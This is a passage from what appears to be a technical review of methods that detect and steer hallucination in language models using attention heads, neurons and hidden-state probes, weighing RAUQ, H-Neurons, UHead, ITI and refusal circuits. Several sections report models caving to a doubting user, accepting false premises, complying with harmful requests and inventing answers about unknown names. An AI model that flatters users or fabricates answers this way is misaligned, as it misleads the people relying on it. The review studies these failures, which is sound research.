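RAUQ has the best average score in all four models. Some of its most consistent gains are in translation, where it beats perplexity by 0.03 to 0.11 on the German-English dataset. On TriviaQA, which comes closest to testing what a model does and doesn't know, it never beats the plain probability of the answer. Its overall advantage is also small in AUROC, with 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

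### RAUQ against trained detectors

Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared RAUQ with detectors that learn from labelled answers, using Llama-3.1 8B and ten of the datasets. They trained each detector either on the test dataset's own training examples or on the other nine datasets. The table gives the average PRR for RAUQ and some of these detectors. The figure for perplexity is the average of its published scores on the same ten datasets.

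| Detector | What it reads | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier) | Hidden states | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback ratios | Attention weights | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| TAD | Attention features | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| RAUQ | Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.432 (no training) | 0.432 (no training) |
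| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.385 (no training) | 0.385 (no training) |

With training examples from the same dataset, the best hidden-state detector, Sheeps, clearly beats RAUQ, scoring higher on seven of the ten datasets and tying on another. Vazhentsev and colleagues nonetheless conclude that only attention-based detectors beat RAUQ in this setting. TAD, which uses attention, does slightly better than Sheeps, so attention features can at least match hidden states when a detector can learn from many heads.

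All the trained detectors do much worse on new datasets, whichever internal quantity they use. RAUQ does better there, but this is little evidence about attention heads, because perplexity ignores attention and also beats every trained detector. The best of the seven trained detectors that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested reached 0.279, and it too uses the probability of the answer. The test is also severe, because detectors trained partly on summaries and translations are used to judge trivia answers. Training them on other sets of factual questions would better test a knowledge-boundary signal.

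### How much the selected heads add

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the contribution of RAUQ's head selection separately by modifying Attention Score, an older detector that uses attention weights but no token probabilities. When restricted to the answer's tokens, Attention Score had an average PRR of 0.101 on the 12 datasets. Selecting heads by RAUQ's rule raised that to 0.144. Full RAUQ, which also uses token probabilities and the recurrent formula, reached 0.413.

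The selected heads are therefore weak detectors without the probabilities. Their gain of 0.043 is also uneven across datasets. Selecting heads raised the score by 0.13 to 0.19 on three datasets and by 0.02 on TriviaQA, but lowered it by 0.16 on another. On TruthfulQA, the version with selected heads scored −0.025, no better than chance. Heads that differ clearly between the ten best and ten worst answers may not distinguish good from bad among the rest.

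Another test removed the attention weights from the recurrent formula and kept everything else. Average PRR fell from 0.413 to 0.330. That drop exaggerates the heads' contribution, because without the weights the recurrence pushes PRR below perplexity's 0.370. The full formula's gain of 0.043 over perplexity is a better estimate of what the heads and the recurrence add together. On TriviaQA, removing the weights lowered PRR only from 0.522 to 0.514.

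The heads probably contribute even less in instruction-tuned models, where $\alpha$ is 0.9 and they have little influence. The closest baseline is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which doesn't use attention. Across Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, RAUQ had an average PRR of 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the baseline. In the Llama model, switching RAUQ from token probabilities to entropy, with a suitable $\alpha$ for each, raised its PRR from 0.367 to 0.400.

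### One head or the average of all heads

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested whether selecting a head helps. They kept RAUQ's formula but replaced the selected head's weight with the average across all heads in the layer. Another version used attention rollout, which multiplies the averaged attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how information flows through the model. They pooled the answers from all datasets and computed one AUROC for each of six instruction-tuned models.

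| Model | Perplexity | Selected head | Average of all heads | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.758 | 0.794 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Falcon-10B | 0.756 | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.676 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.764 |

The average of all heads does slightly better than the selected head in five models and slightly worse in Gemma. If only a few heads carried the signal, averaging them with the others should have weakened it, as it did in Vazhentsev and colleagues' examples. The selected head scored higher on one dataset, which contains passages that contradict themselves. In Qwen, it scored 0.709 there and the average scored 0.696.

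These differences are small, and Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on some of the datasets they used for testing. More seriously, the scores may not depend much on attention. One of their variants averages a head's weights over all earlier tokens, including the prompt. Attention weights add up to one, so this average depends almost entirely on the number of tokens, wherever the head attends. With 100 earlier tokens, it is at most 0.01. Combined with averaging over heads, this variant still scored 0.766 to 0.803 across the six models, about the same as the other variants.

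RAUQ's formula suggests an explanation. If the attention weight is close to zero, the score of every token after the first is about $\alpha P_i$. Assuming the variants keep RAUQ's rule that the first token's score is its full probability, the uncertainty of an answer with $N$ tokens is approximately

$$u \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_i + \frac{N-1}{N}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first part is the logarithm of perplexity, and the second depends only on length. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the second part is 0 for a one-token answer, 1.29 for five tokens and 1.45 for ten. Longer answers therefore count as more uncertain even if the model gave every token the same probability.

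This would help wherever wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Pooling the datasets could strengthen the effect, because a detector then gains by separating datasets with short, mostly correct answers from those with long, mostly wrong ones. The original RAUQ also discounts every token after the first, though less when the selected head's attention weight is high. Replacing every attention weight with the same constant would show how much of RAUQ's gain over perplexity comes from length.

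Hajji and colleagues also separated errors of knowledge from errors in following a supplied text. The best detector on questions that test knowledge was semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings disagree. The attention-based variants did best on errors in following a supplied text, which are less relevant to what a model does not know.

### H-Neurons against random neurons

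Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons only with random neurons, which scored above 50% in all 24 tests. They didn't compare them with a probe on the full hidden state, so their results don't show whether H-Neurons contain most of the hidden state's information about errors.

On TriviaQA, H-Neurons detected errors with 78.4% accuracy in Mistral-7B and 70.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures correspond roughly to AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.77, if the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. Orgad and colleagues' probes on a whole layer's output at the exact answer scored 0.85 in an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and 0.83 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. H-Neurons seem to be in the same range, which is impressive for so few neurons. But the model versions, questions and sampling all differed, and the conversion assumes the best possible cut-off, so these figures cannot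 show which method is better.

A researcher could easily compare the H-Neurons with the hidden state directly. After recording both at the same answer tokens, they could train one linear probe on the H-Neurons, another on the best layer's hidden state and a third on both. If the combined probe did no better than the H-Neuron probe, the hidden state would add nothing to the H-Neurons that a linear probe could use.

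### Detectors that use many components

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, come closer to a fair comparison of attention with hidden states. They had Mistral 7B Instruct write biographies, and GPT-4o divided the text into claims and labelled each as supported or unsupported. They then trained UHead, which is a small separate transformer and not an attention head, to predict from the language model's internal activity which claims are false. Its usual inputs are every head's attention to a few preceding tokens and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

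To compare inputs, they retrained this network on different sets of features and tuned each version separately. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) as a percentage. The chance level for PR-AUC, unlike that for AUROC, equals the share of false claims, which was 29% in the test biographies.

| Input features | PR-AUC on validation biographies |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 58.2 |
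| Factoscope features (hidden states, token ranks and similarities) | 58.8 |
| Attention weights, token probabilities and hidden states | 58.9 |
| Lookback ratios | 60.9 |
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 64.2 |

Attention does better here, but the gap between 58.2 and 64.2 partly reflects the token probabilities. Lookback ratios, which contain only attention, lead by 2.7 points. Shelmanov and colleagues tuned the networks on the same validation biographies they used for this table, so all the scores may be somewhat too high.

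Adding hidden states to the best set of features lowered the score from 64.2 to 58.9 (third row). Extra inputs cannot remove information, so these results don't measure how much information each source contains. Shelmanov and colleagues report that networks with hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those using attention might not overfit even after ten. Attention features were easier to learn from with about 3,300 biography prompts. A strongly regularized linear probe, or much more data, might rank the sources differently.

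UHead kept its advantage in tests on claims about seven other subjects, such as cities, films and books. Its PR-AUC averaged 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the same architecture with Factoscope features.

Shelmanov and colleagues found that attention to the preceding token correlates with hallucination in a small subset of heads and hardly at all in most others. Their detector, UHead, uses all the heads, so none of this shows that a few are enough to predict errors. Retraining UHead on that subset alone would test this directly.

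In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) describe an error detector called Gnosis. It compresses the final-layer hidden states of the whole text and the attention maps of every head to a fixed size, then feeds both to a network with about 5 million parameters. For Qwen3 1.7B, its AUROC was 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.95 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.71 and 0.86 for a small non-linear probe on hidden states.

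Gnosis reads the whole text and has more capacity than the probe, so this gap doesn't show what the attention maps add. A high score may not require access to the model's internal state, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 judging the same TriviaQA answers from the text alone. For another model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, Gnosis led 0.89 to 0.84.

### The comparisons and their flaws

Every comparison in the table below fails at least one condition of a fair test. Together, they suggest that attention patterns from many heads can predict errors about as well as hidden states do, and sometimes better when training data is limited. The evidence that a few heads can replace the hidden state is much weaker, because the heads RAUQ selects predict errors poorly without token probabilities. The H-Neurons experiments don't include the comparison that would settle whether a few neurons can replace the hidden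 state.

| Comparison | Result | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Head Entropy and hidden states, question only | AUROC 0.74 and 0.63 | The hidden-state probe reads only the final layer |
| Head Entropy and lookback ratios, new datasets | AUROC 0.76 and 0.70 | Both measure attention |
| RAUQ and perplexity, Llama-3.1 8B | PRR 0.413 and 0.370 | RAUQ's formula may also reward shorter answers |
| RAUQ and Sheeps, same dataset | PRR 0.432 and 0.511 | Only Sheeps learns from labelled answers |
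| RAUQ and Sheeps, new datasets | PRR 0.432 and 0.221 | Training mixes very different tasks, and perplexity also beats Sheeps |
| Selected head and average of all heads, six models | Average AUROC 0.789 and 0.793 | The scores may depend more on answer length than on attention |
| H-Neurons and random neurons, Mistral-7B on TriviaQA | Accuracy 78.4% and 61.7% | There is no hidden-state probe |
| UHead with attention and token probabilities, and with hidden states | PR-AUC 64.2 and 58.2 | Only one version has token probabilities, and the other overfits quickly |
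| Gnosis and a hidden-state probe, Qwen3 1.7B on TriviaQA | AUROC 0.87 and 0.71 | Gnosis has more inputs and a larger network |

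## What happens when the neurons, heads or directions are altered

A detector can predict errors from activity that has no influence on the model's answers, so researchers also alter the signal to test whether it affects them. In the results so far, altering H-Neurons changes how readily a model goes along with its user but has little clear effect on how many facts it gets right. Altering a direction for unfamiliar names has a large effect on whether a model declines to answer, and also changes which tokens attention heads attend to.

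### What an intervention can show

Adding or amplifying a signal tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. One result doesn't imply the other. If a model has several mechanisms that can each cause a refusal, strengthening one could produce refusals even if removing it changed nothing.

In both kinds of test, researchers should make the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons or heads for comparison, because almost any disturbance changes some answers. Preferably, they should choose these from the same layers and repeat the test with several random selections. They also need to check that the model keeps its general ability, since a damaged model may follow instructions less often because it does everything worse.

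In *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), researchers looked for neurons associated with errors in particular fields of a citation, then had the model write citations again with those neurons silenced or amplified. As a control, they silenced the same number of random neurons in five separate trials. The output was valid JSON, a structured data format, in 100% of cases with the selected neurons silenced and in 97% with random neurons silenced. This rules out a collapse in formatting, but the model could still have lost other abilities.

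### Scaling H-Neurons from zero to three times their activity

Gao and colleagues selected H-Neurons because they predict errors, then tested whether these neurons also affect behaviour. They multiplied each H-Neuron's activation by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. A factor of 0 silences the neuron and 1 leaves it unchanged. A single neuron adds so little to its layer's output that scaling it barely changes the length of that output vector, so the neuron's CETT scales by about the same factor.

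The researchers hypothesized that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that invents an answer behaves like one that accepts a false premise. The researchers therefore measured compliance instead of factual errors.

| Test | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | The question has a false premise, such as that cats have feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
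| FaithEval | The prompt supplies a text containing invented facts | Choosing the answer given in the text |
| Sycophancy | The user doubts the model's correct answer | Switching to a wrong answer |

A fourth test measured how often the models went along with harmful requests.

Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. Raising the factor from 0 to 3 would increase compliance by about 9 percentage points in the three smaller models and 7 in the three larger ones, based on average slopes of about 3.03 and 2.40. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. But the difference is weak evidence with only three models in each group, and they also scaled a larger share of the neurons in the smaller models, on average 0.16 per thousand compared with 0.07 in the larger ones.

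Compliance didn't always rise steadily with the amplification factor. On false premises and harmful requests, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors. Gemma-3-4B gave in to the doubting user more often at first, then less often as the factor increased further. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal activity outside its normal range.

The paper describes no random-neuron control for this experiment, so the slopes may include an effect that scaling any small set of neurons would have. But general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. With amplification, the models generally chose the supplied text's answer more often on FaithEval, whereas damage to their reading should have made them choose it less often. With suppression, they generally became better at correcting false premises, when damage should have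 made them worse. The sycophancy test is less informative, because a damaged model is also more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

It is also debatable whether compliance on FaithEval is a fault. The prompt asks for an answer based on the supplied text, so a model that gives the text's answer is following a reasonable instruction.

The experiment is good evidence that H-Neurons influence compliance, but none of the four tests measures how often a model gives a wrong answer because it lacks a fact. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons "proves insufficient for effective control".

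### Why silencing "hallucination neurons" lowers accuracy

Cavus and colleagues measured factual accuracy directly. They silenced or doubled the H-Neurons they had found (nine in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B) and tested each model on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
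| Unaltered model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| H-Neurons silenced | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| H-Neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Silencing the H-Neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or 12 questions in 500. Silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, a difference of five questions. Cavus and colleagues take the result as confirmation that H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their p-value (p < 0.001) compares the model with silenced H-Neurons to the unaltered model, not to the one with silenced random neurons. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as silencing H-Neurons lowered it. Changes of this size may therefore depend little on which neurons are silenced.

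Even if the effect is real, its direction is surprising. If these neurons caused wrong answers, we might expect silencing them to make the model more accurate. But the model would still lack the facts, so it might give a different wrong answer or decline to answer.

Accuracy could also fall because the model declines more questions, since Cavus and colleagues' grading method counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong. With its H-Neurons silenced, it declines 3 of the questions it had got right and 15 of those it had got wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 47%, but the number of false answers falls from 50 to 35. This pattern would fit Gao and colleagues' account, in which H-Neurons promote answering. Counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately would show whether refusals explain the drop in accuracy.

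Alternatively, H-Neurons may help the model produce answers in general and be more active on difficult questions, in which case their activity would predict errors even though they are useful. Doubling their activity also lowered accuracy in both models, which fits the idea that any departure from normal activity does some harm. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability and acknowledge that they cannot rule out general damage.

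How they selected the neurons may also matter. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they did not tune the penalty to preserve performance with the neurons silenced, so their lists could more easily include neurons the model needs.

Vaddi and Vaddi found no effect. They multiplied the activity of H-Neurons by five factors from 0 to 3 in three models, using 200 held-out questions from each of six domains. Silencing the neurons raised the error rate in the domain they came from by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about seven answers in 3,600. Tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons also made almost no difference. Because some of their probes had done worse than chance on new domains, Vaddi and Vaddi had warned that suppressing one domain's H-Neurons might increase errors in another. In this test, suppressing them changed the error rate in other domains by only 0.01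 points.

They conclude that H-Neurons indicate hallucination but are not a means of controlling it. That is reasonable for factual accuracy, but their test could hardly detect a change in compliance. In five of the six domains, the model chooses among fixed options or labels, so it would have little opportunity to say "I don't know" even if it had become more willing to.

### Shifting the output of attention heads

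The best-known intervention on heads is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Their probes had separated true from false answers about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model did when writing. To close this gap, they pushed the output of the most predictive heads towards the values typical of true answers.

In each selected head $h$, they computed a direction $\theta_h$ from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones, and the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the head's outputs along it. At every token the model writes, ITI changes the layer's update to

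$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h Q_h\left(\mathrm{Att}_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h$ is the head's normal output, $Q_h$ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For every other head, $\theta_h$ is zero. If $\alpha$ is 5 and a head's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 along its direction, ITI adds 1 unit along that direction at every token, whatever the question.

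On TruthfulQA, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, from 32.5% to 65.1%. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model can improve its score by declining to answer. Li and colleagues therefore mainly used the product of the truthfulness and informativeness scores. They reported a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness as the intervention strength $\alpha$ increased, and also measured how much the intervention changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

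Later results are weaker and harder to compare. According to *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025), its ITI scores differ from the originals because the GPT-3 models Li and colleagues used as judges are no longer available. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) used GPT-5.1 as the judge and describes the gains from ITI as modest. With ITI, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 57.6% for truthfulness but 27.8% for informativeness.

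*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) also measures general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. The table compares ITI with ActAdd, a method that adds a vector to the hidden state. All scores are percentages, and the combined score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness.

| Model | Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined | MMLU |
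|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 50.6 | 96.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| | ITI | 50.2 | 94.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| | ActAdd | 67.9 | 86.8 | 59.0 | 35.3 |
| 8B model | None | 47.4 | 97.4 | 46.2 | 64.7 |
| | ITI | 59.1 | 90.1 | 53.2 | 67.2 |
| | ActAdd | 65.3 | 90.8 | 59.1 | 46.6 |

ITI did not help the smaller model and helped the larger one moderately, and it did not lower the MMLU score of either. ActAdd scored better on TruthfulQA but lowered the models' MMLU scores by 17 and 18 points. An intervention can therefore raise a model's truthfulness score while badly damaging its ability to answer other questions.

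ITI also makes the same shift whether or not the model was about to answer correctly. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that this can spoil right answers, and gets better results by intervening only when a probe indicates a problem. In its multiple-choice tests, a method that shifts a whole layer sometimes worked better than ITI, so restricting the change to selected heads did not consistently help.

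### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Li and colleagues' success suggested that the selected heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch tested this inference on Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025). They applied ITI to the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and to 16 random heads, repeating the random draw 16 times. ITI worked much better on the selected heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

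The same activations determine both which heads ITI selects and how it shifts them, so this is weaker evidence for localisation than it looks. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, and adding it to the head's output should not help, though some other change to that head might.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit that changed only the heads in each set. They trained the edit on pairs of true and false answers to make the true ones more probable, and let its strength depend on the input. With this method, the 16 random heads often worked as well as the 16 selected ones, and both sets worked nearly as well as an edit that could change every head in the model.

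They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them worked about as well as the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If that proportion held throughout the model, about 200 of its 1,024 heads would each be enough.

This may be because all heads write to the same hidden state, the residual stream, so a trained edit can add a useful vector through any of them, even one that normally contributes nothing relevant. The experiment therefore shows that successful editing at a location is poor evidence that the model normally keeps the information there. It doesn't show that the selected heads lack the information or that every head carries it.

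The heads with accurate probes retained a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of by what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest these heads could have some special connection to what the model knows, but caution that the result doesn't establish this.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had examined a similar question about stored facts. It compared the layers where restoring normal activity best recovered a fact with the layers where editing the weights best replaced it. According to Wang and Veitch's summary, the recovery results gave no useful guidance about which layers to edit.

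These results also limit what one can conclude from H-Neurons. Even if amplifying those neurons had a large effect, other neurons might be able to produce it too. Testing this would require an optimised change to random neurons, in addition to the usual control of scaling random neurons by a fixed factor.

### Steering along the directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues intervened on the SAE latents that respond to whether a name is familiar. To strengthen a latent with direction $d$, they added a multiple of it to the hidden state,

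$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. They tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about names it did not recognise, and counted refusals by searching for typical phrases about lacking information.

The unaltered model refused some of these questions. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made it refuse nearly all of them and decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the unaltered model declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the known-name latent was strengthened.

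The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. If the two were at right angles, their sum would be √5 (about 2.24) times as long as the original hidden state, and normalisation would shrink the original content to 45% of its former size. Adding a vector that large could disrupt a model whatever the vector's direction. Ferrando and colleagues therefore repeated the test with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, and the unknown-name latent produced far more refusals than the random ones.

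When Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. This is stronger evidence than steering alone that the unaltered model was using the direction to produce refusals. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

Because the SAEs came from the base model and the refusals from the chat model, Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing signal. Gao and colleagues similarly found that H-Neuron probes also work on base models, but Ferrando and colleagues' evidence includes an effect on behaviour.

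The same latents also had a small effect on Gemma's answers when it was asked directly whether it knew a name. For prompts such as "Are you sure you know the movie 20 Angry Men? Answer yes or no", the researchers compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Strengthening the unknown-name latent on familiar names moved the scores towards "No", and strengthening the known-name latent on unfamiliar names moved them towards "Yes". But the unaltered model already favoured "Yes" for unfamiliar names, so its answers were a poor guide to which names it knew, even though familiar and unfamiliar names were clearly distinguishable in its hidden state.

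### How a direction changes the attention of heads

Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the latents affect factual recall, in which attention heads move a stored attribute from the name to the end of the prompt. To find the heads involved, they ran Gemma 2 2B on a prompt with an unknown name and copied in activations from a prompt with a known name. They measured how far each copied activation moved the prediction towards that of the known-name prompt. Head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20 mattered for all the types of name they tested.

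Both heads attended to known names more than to unknown ones. To test whether the familiarity signal causes this difference, the researchers altered the hidden state at the last token of the name and measured attention again. Strengthening the unknown-name latent reduced attention to the name, even when the name was familiar, and strengthening the known-name latent increased it. They repeated the test with random vectors and random latents as controls. The familiarity latents had the clearest effects in the heads that extract attributes. The unknown-name latents had a subtler effect in Gemma 2 9B.

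Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the latents act through the head's keys. A head scores an earlier token by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector that it computes from the earlier token's hidden state. Leaving normalisation aside, adding $\alpha d$ to that hidden state changes the score by

$$\Delta = \alpha\; q \cdot (W_K d)$$

where $q$ is the query and $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys (models usually also divide by a constant). Softmax turns a change in the score into a multiplication. Suppose the name has half of a head's attention and $\Delta$ is −2. The ratio of its weight to that of all other tokens falls from 1 to $e^{-2}$, or 0.14, so its share of attention falls from 50% to 12%. The head then copies much less from the name.

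Ferrando and colleagues' experiments connect two earlier findings that seemed to support different views. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had found that models make more errors when they attend less to the name in a question, and studies using probes and SAEs had found a familiarity signal in the hidden state at that name. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, changing the familiarity signal changes how much the model attends to the name. A detector based on attention and a probe on the hidden state may therefore measure the same signal at two points along one pathway. The signal is localised in the heads, in that a few of them respond to it most strongly, but it is still unclear how many components write to the direction they respond to.

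The experiment doesn't show that refusals depend on these heads. Reduced attention would make recall harder, but the direction could also trigger a refusal through another mechanism, particularly because the refusal experiment also altered tokens after the name. A researcher could test this by strengthening the unknown-name latent while holding the heads' attention at its normal values, much as Stolfo and colleagues held the normalisation fixed when they silenced entropy neurons. If the model still refused, the change in attention would not be necessary for the refusal.

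### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe such a route in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that uses features, similar to SAE latents, instead of neurons. They could then trace which features strengthened or weakened others on a given prompt, and check the result by intervening in the original model.

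Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question names someone familiar, features for known entities inhibit this group and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "basketball" because the inhibition is strong. When asked about the invented name Michael Batkin, the model declines to answer because the "can't answer" features stay active. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

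This circuit suggests how a model can hallucinate about a subject it recognises. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues propose that the familiar name switched off the default refusal even though the model could not recall a suitable paper. The model could fail in the same way on a question about Tiztoutine's population if the town's name is familiar enough.

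In both studies, recognising a name affects whether the model answers, but the signal that matters most differs. In Haiku, refusal is the default and recognising a name suppresses it. In Gemma, the unknown-name direction has the larger effect, and strengthening the known-name latent reduces refusals only slightly. Both signals may operate in both models with different strengths, because developers train chat models to refuse in different ways.

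The two studies also cover different parts of the pathway. Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method takes the attention weights from the original run as given, so it cannot explain why a head attends less to an unfamiliar name. Ferrando and colleagues measured that drop in attention directly. The studies suggest that early layers produce a familiarity signal at the name, which helps determine how much information the heads extract and whether the default refusal stays on. Nobody has yet traced both effects in the same model.

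### A clear signal with little effect on abstention

A signal can be easy to detect and still have little influence on whether a model declines to answer. A 2026 forum report tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 3,369 questions, of which about 1,030 have no definite answer because they are, for example, subjective or about the future. A linear probe on the layer 15 hidden state at the last prompt token told the two kinds of question apart with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

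The model also abstained on 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), a slightly higher rate than on the unanswerable ones. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than those it declined.

Some of this gap may come from the labels. A 3-billion-parameter model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and the researchers checked only 15 of its judgements by hand. Discussing a subjective question is also often a reasonable response, so not all of the answers to unanswerable questions were hallucinations.

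The default-refusal circuit is another possible explanation. If recognising the subject of a question switches off refusal, a model will tend to answer unanswerable questions about familiar subjects and decline answerable ones about obscure subjects. The answerability direction could then be clear in the hidden state without affecting the model's decision. The experiment read the direction but did not alter it. Steering along it, with random directions as a control, would show whether it can change how often the model abstains. Comparing questions about familiar and obscure subjects would show whether familiarity explains the pattern better.

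## Whether the signal is about the model's own knowledge

A component that predicts a model's errors on ordinary trivia doesn't necessarily track the model's own knowledge. It may respond only to how obscure the subject is, which would also predict errors because models tend to lack obscure facts. Suppose that, of two similar language models, only one learned the population of the town of Tiztoutine in training. A component that tracks its own model's knowledge should behave differently in the two models when they are asked for the population, while one that responds only to the town's obscurity would behave the same way in both.

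### Five readings of a predictive component

| Reading | What the component responds to | What only this reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Whether this model can produce the right answer | When two models disagree, the signal follows the model it comes from |
| Question difficulty | How hard the question is for models in general | Another model's hidden states predict the errors equally well |
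| Familiarity | How much the training text contained about a name | The signal is the same for every question about one subject |
| Next-token uncertainty | How spread out the next-token probabilities are | The signal adds nothing once a detector has those probabilities |
| Compliance | How inclined the model is to do what the user asks | The signal also affects requests that don't depend on facts, such as harmful ones |

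The readings overlap. For example, a question about an obscure town is hard for most models, contains an unfamiliar name and leaves the model unsure of the next token. Researchers therefore need cases where the readings predict different results.

Some evidence suggests that the signal reflects how hard a problem is rather than what the model itself knows. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) looks only at competition mathematics problems that a model solved. The variation in the model's answers and the length of its solutions still carried information about how hard the problem was for other models. Both are measures of the model's output, though, and a hidden state may contain more information.

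Next-token uncertainty probably doesn't fully explain the signal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sampled five answers to each of 4,000 factual questions and tested how well a probe could separate questions with at least one correct sample from the rest. The probe did this better than the entropy of the first answer token in all three models. Without the questions on which the models abstained, it still did better in only two of the three.

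### A model's own states and another model's

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal reflects a model's own knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. For example, they trained two linear probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer a question correctly, one on Llama's hidden states and the other on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states for the same question. If Llama's states contain information about its own knowledge that Gemma's lack, the Llama probe should do better.

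They made this comparison in both directions for each pair of Llama, Gemma and Qwen-2.5-7B, and also tried a model built only to produce text embeddings. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its passages) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). The probes took their input from the last token of the question at every fifth layer.

On the full datasets, a model's own states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' states did. On factual questions, Gemma's states predicted Gemma's success slightly better than any other model's did, by about 0.02 in AUROC averaged over layers. But Gemma's states were usually also the best predictors of the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

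Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was masking self-knowledge. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Suppose models A and B are both right on 50 of 100 questions, both wrong on 30, and each right alone on 10. A probe that perfectly detected B's knowledge, and nothing about A's, would still predict A's success with an AUROC of 0.79.

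They therefore kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own states now predicted better than the other model's states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The average advantage was modest, about 5% of the gap between the other model's AUROC and a perfect score. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

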